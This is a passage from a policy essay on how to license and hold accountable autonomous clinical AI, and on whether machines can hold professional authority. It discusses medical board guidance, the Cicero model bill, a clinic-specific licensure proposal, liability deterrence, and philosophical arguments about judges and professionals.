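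State medical boards have moved in the same direction. Their umbrella body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in 2024. According to Law360, this guidance left responsibility with the doctor even when a hospital had supplied the AI. That rule assumes that a doctor makes the decision. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a group to draft recommendations for state boards, citing the spread of trials in which states relax their usual rules (FSMB, 2026). In Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, eleven organisations asked the FSMB to go further and press boards to oppose such systems until their legality and safety had been reviewed.

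The Federation announced its recommendations on 8 December. They call for physician-level standards and tighter accountability for AI that delivers medical services such as diagnosis or prescription renewal (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). Each state board will decide whether to adopt them.

### Licensing the company

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, proposes licensing the company that operates clinical AI. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), defines the licence holder as "a corporate or legal entity". Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 did not pass, according to Nonalgorithmic. ALEC, an association of state legislators that circulates model bills, has posted the model bill as a draft for members to debate, under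 the title *Clinical AI Services Act*.

A company is much easier to hold to account than a version or a function. Under the bill, the company owes the patient the same standard of care as a prudent human provider and must carry malpractice insurance. The state can fine it, put it on probation or revoke its licence. As a check on character, anyone who owns 10% or more of the company must pass a criminal background check.

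The man with the heart attack could therefore sue the health company and recover his lost wages and medical bills. But new licensees spend at least two years on a provisional licence, unless the state agrees to shorten this. During that time, the bill caps damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. Each company must name a physician as medical director, but the post alone doesn't make that physician liable for what the AI does.

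The insurance may also be too small for a fault that the software repeats. The bill's example is cover of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, though the amount is meant to reflect the number of patients. If the update gave the same bad advice to 40 people with heart attacks before anyone noticed, $3 million would come to $75,000 each.

The bill does not require the company to get approval for an update, but the company must keep a copy of every version for two years so that investigators can replay a patient's case. This is a good idea, but the bill exempts parts the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model. In the clinic's case, the company might keep only its own instructions to the model. The company's insurance must also last a year longer than patients have to sue for malpractice. In a state that gives them two years, the company would have to keep its insurance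 for three years but its copies for only two.

The most controversial provision gives the state 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if a longer ethics review is needed. If officials miss the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements, whereas a medical graduate can't treat patients just because the regulator has a backlog. The provisional licence lasts for 90 days or until officials decide. Officials can restrict what the company does in the meantime, but if they haven't assessed the application, they are unlikely to know which restrictions it needs.

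The institute's defence is that delay also harms patients, who already suffer from shortages of doctors, and it is right about that. An official who approves a dangerous system will be in the newspapers, while one who delays a good application for a year probably won't, and a deadline corrects some of that imbalance. But the bill could have made the state refund the fee or explain the delay to a court, since an office's silence is no evidence that a machine can recognise a heart attack.

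Other clauses weaken the trial period. The state may limit a new company to certain areas or a maximum number of patients. Neither limit applies to patients who consent and have a doctor's referral if they have a life-threatening illness or several chronic conditions, or live in an area short of doctors. Tens of millions of Americans live in such areas. The limit on numbers exists because nobody yet knows how often the system fails, but the exceptions admit the people for whom a failure would be worst.

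Any general rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do also needs a two-thirds vote of a nine-member advisory board. That is six votes, so the four members appointed for expertise in fields such as technology, ethics and administration can together block it. The bill would also bar other licensing boards from restricting the use of a licensed service, which would have left Utah's medical board with even less influence over the prescription trial there. The bill says that oversight should not protect the economic interests of the traditional professions. That is a fair concern, but so is Bihorac's reply that the bill's damages cap and two-thirds rule plainly serve the economic interests of AI companies.

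### Licensing one model in one clinic

In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licence that depends on where the machine works. According to IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), they start from the view that a shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for AI that decides without a person reviewing each case, and that existing rules are poorly suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems.

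In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explained how the licence would work, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The model would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three steps of the American medical licensing examination. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting, renewable every year or two. A new federal office would certify competence, and states would keep control of matters such as supervision and enforcement.

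The institution that uses the machine "carries real responsibility", Bergman said, and has to measure results in its own patients. Bergman's example was the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system. The vendor's good results did not guarantee that the system would perform well elsewhere. A clinic with many older farm workers might have noticed that the new version gave too little weight to chest pain after heavy work, even if it performed well nationally.

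The clinics that most need the machine are the least able to oversee it. A university hospital can set up a committee to test each update before it reaches a patient. A clinic with no doctors can't, and if it pays the health company to do the testing, the company is checking its own work. Several small clinics could share an independent testing service, but someone would have to fund it.

Aviation suggests a way to combine these approaches. An American airline holds its own operating certificate, and the attached documents list the aircraft and kinds of flying it covers. The airline must also appoint people to posts such as director of safety. A licence for clinical AI could name the health company as its holder and list the approved versions, functions and clinics. Under such a licence, the company's midnight update would have installed a version that wasn't on the list. Investigators could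 then act against the company without first proving that the update was bad or working out whether the clinic should have noticed.

### Whether sanctions can work

A doctor who might lose her career has a reason to look twice at a man with chest pain. Software has no career to lose, so threats can't make it more careful. Bihorac makes a version of this objection to the Cicero bill, arguing that a physician's licence binds a person whom a board can examine and discipline, while the bill would license a company, which can be fined but leaves the decisions to software.

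The usual reply is that the threat of liability only has to influence the people who decide whether to test the software. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of causing one serious injury, for which the company would owe $1 million for lost earnings and care and $4 million for pain and suffering. The expected cost is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. If a $60,000 test would catch the fault, a company that cares only about money will run it.

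By the same arithmetic, deterrence can easily fail. The expected cost falls to $30,000 if the law caps damages for pain and suffering at $500,000, and to $50,000 if only half of injured patients sue. Both figures are below the price of the test, so skipping it becomes cheaper. The economist Steven Shavell described another weakness in 1986. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a start-up with few assets has little reason to guard against a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over.

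Liability may not deter doctors very well either. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) matched hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. If machines kept full records that patients and regulators could see, mistakes could be easier to discover and the threat of a claim more credible.

Losing a licence is probably a stronger threat to a company than a fine. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 over its false report, a trivial sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its California permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and just over a year later General Motors gave up on robotaxis, citing the cost and the competition.

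But a regulator may hesitate to revoke a company's licence, because that stops every copy of its system at once, whereas striking off a doctor removes only one doctor. If the system is the only source of primary care in 30 counties, the regulator has to weigh the risk that it will mishandle another heart attack against leaving all its patients with nobody to consult. The Cicero bill requires a plan for closing down, including the transfer of patients' records within 72 hours, but transferring records doesn't replace the lost care. Regulators should therefore also be able to impose smaller sanctions, such as requiring a return to the previous version or suspending one function.

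People inside the company can also have something to lose. Since 2016 Britain has required banks to make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Under a similar rule, the person responsible for clinical safety at the health company would have to explain why the update went out at midnight without a check on chest pain. This would restore much of what Bihorac thinks is missing, as long as that person has the power to stop an update.

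### Passing every test and still lacking the power to judge

So far this section has covered who answers for a machine that is allowed to act. Permission to act is separate from competence, and this is clearest for judges. A salaried judge in England and Wales must retire at 75 and then loses the power to send people to prison, although she knows as much law as she did the day before.

The US Supreme Court enforced this distinction in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018). An administrative judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission had found that an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, misled clients. Agency staff had appointed the judge, although the Constitution required the commission itself or another proper authority to do it. The Court ordered a new hearing before someone else, without finding that the judge had decided the case badly.

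Doing well in examinations therefore can't make a machine a judge. A lay magistrate with a few days' training can send people to prison because the state has appointed her. GPT-5 applied the expected law in all 200 runs of the car accident case, but it has no authority to decide a speeding fine. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

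A legislature could change this. Bressman and colleagues note that Congress has been considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. People can also confer some authority by agreement, as when a contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, with a human arbitrator reviewing its work. Two building firms that agreed to this can hardly complain that the machine had no right to decide, but a criminal defendant could, having made no such agreement.

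The AMA similarly accepts that a machine may perform a clinical function, but not that it may hold a physician's licence. Doctors may partly be protecting their title and income, but that doesn't settle whether people lose anything when a competent machine takes a professional's place.

### Vulnerability and moral equality

Sylvie Delacroix, a legal philosopher, thinks they can. In *Computer systems fit for the legal profession?* (2018), she starts from the position of someone who needs a professional. A woman who may lose custody of her child depends on a lawyer whose knowledge she can't check. Someone so dependent can easily be treated as a file to process. Delacroix argues that professionals have a special responsibility to respond to this vulnerability, and that society's commitment to moral equality is at stake each time they do so or fail to.

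If she is right, good results aren't enough to justify replacing lawyers with machines. The default should be systems that help professionals meet their responsibility, and anyone who wants to replace the professionals has to justify it. Nonalgorithmic raises a similar worry about medicine. Under the Cicero bill, a sick person would have a legal relationship with something that has duties and liabilities but cannot share the experience of being ill or mortal.

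Delacroix was responding to Richard and Daniel Susskind, a father and son who write about technology and work. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), they argue that professions exist because nobody can know everything and people need access to expertise. Society gave doctors and lawyers exclusive rights in return for providing it. The Susskinds think the professions no longer do this well, since most people can't afford a good lawyer. If machines can provide the expertise more cheaply and at least as well, exclusive rights are hard to defend. Richard Susskind has since said more bluntly that patients want health rather than neurosurgeons.

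The Susskinds' answer is very strong for the man with chest pain, who wants to survive and whose clinic has no doctor. Leaving rural patients without care because a machine can't respect them properly would be a poor way to honour their equality. Many appointments with human doctors also fall short of Delacroix's ideal. A doctor with seven minutes and a full waiting room may barely look up from the screen.

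The argument is weaker for the custody case. There is often no agreed outcome for scoring the decision, so "better results" may mean little more than agreement with other judges. The way a court treats the mother is also part of what it owes her. If she loses, she may reasonably want the decision to come from someone who had to listen to her, who could understand what losing a child would mean, and who will have to live with having decided it. The Susskinds leave some room for this, since they accept that there may be moral limits to what machines should do and want the public to debate those limits.

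An experiment by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) suggests that people want a human judge partly because they want a hearing. Thousands of American adults rated the fairness of hypothetical proceedings before human and AI judges. They rated the human judges as fairer, but a hearing and an understandable decision closed much of the gap, and an AI judge that offered them could seem about as fair as a human judge who didn't. Delacroix could reply that being treated as an equal is different from feeling that the process was fair, and that a survey can't be used to distinguish the two. Still, the finding gives courts an immediate reason to worry about four-minute hearings, whether the judge is a human or a machine.
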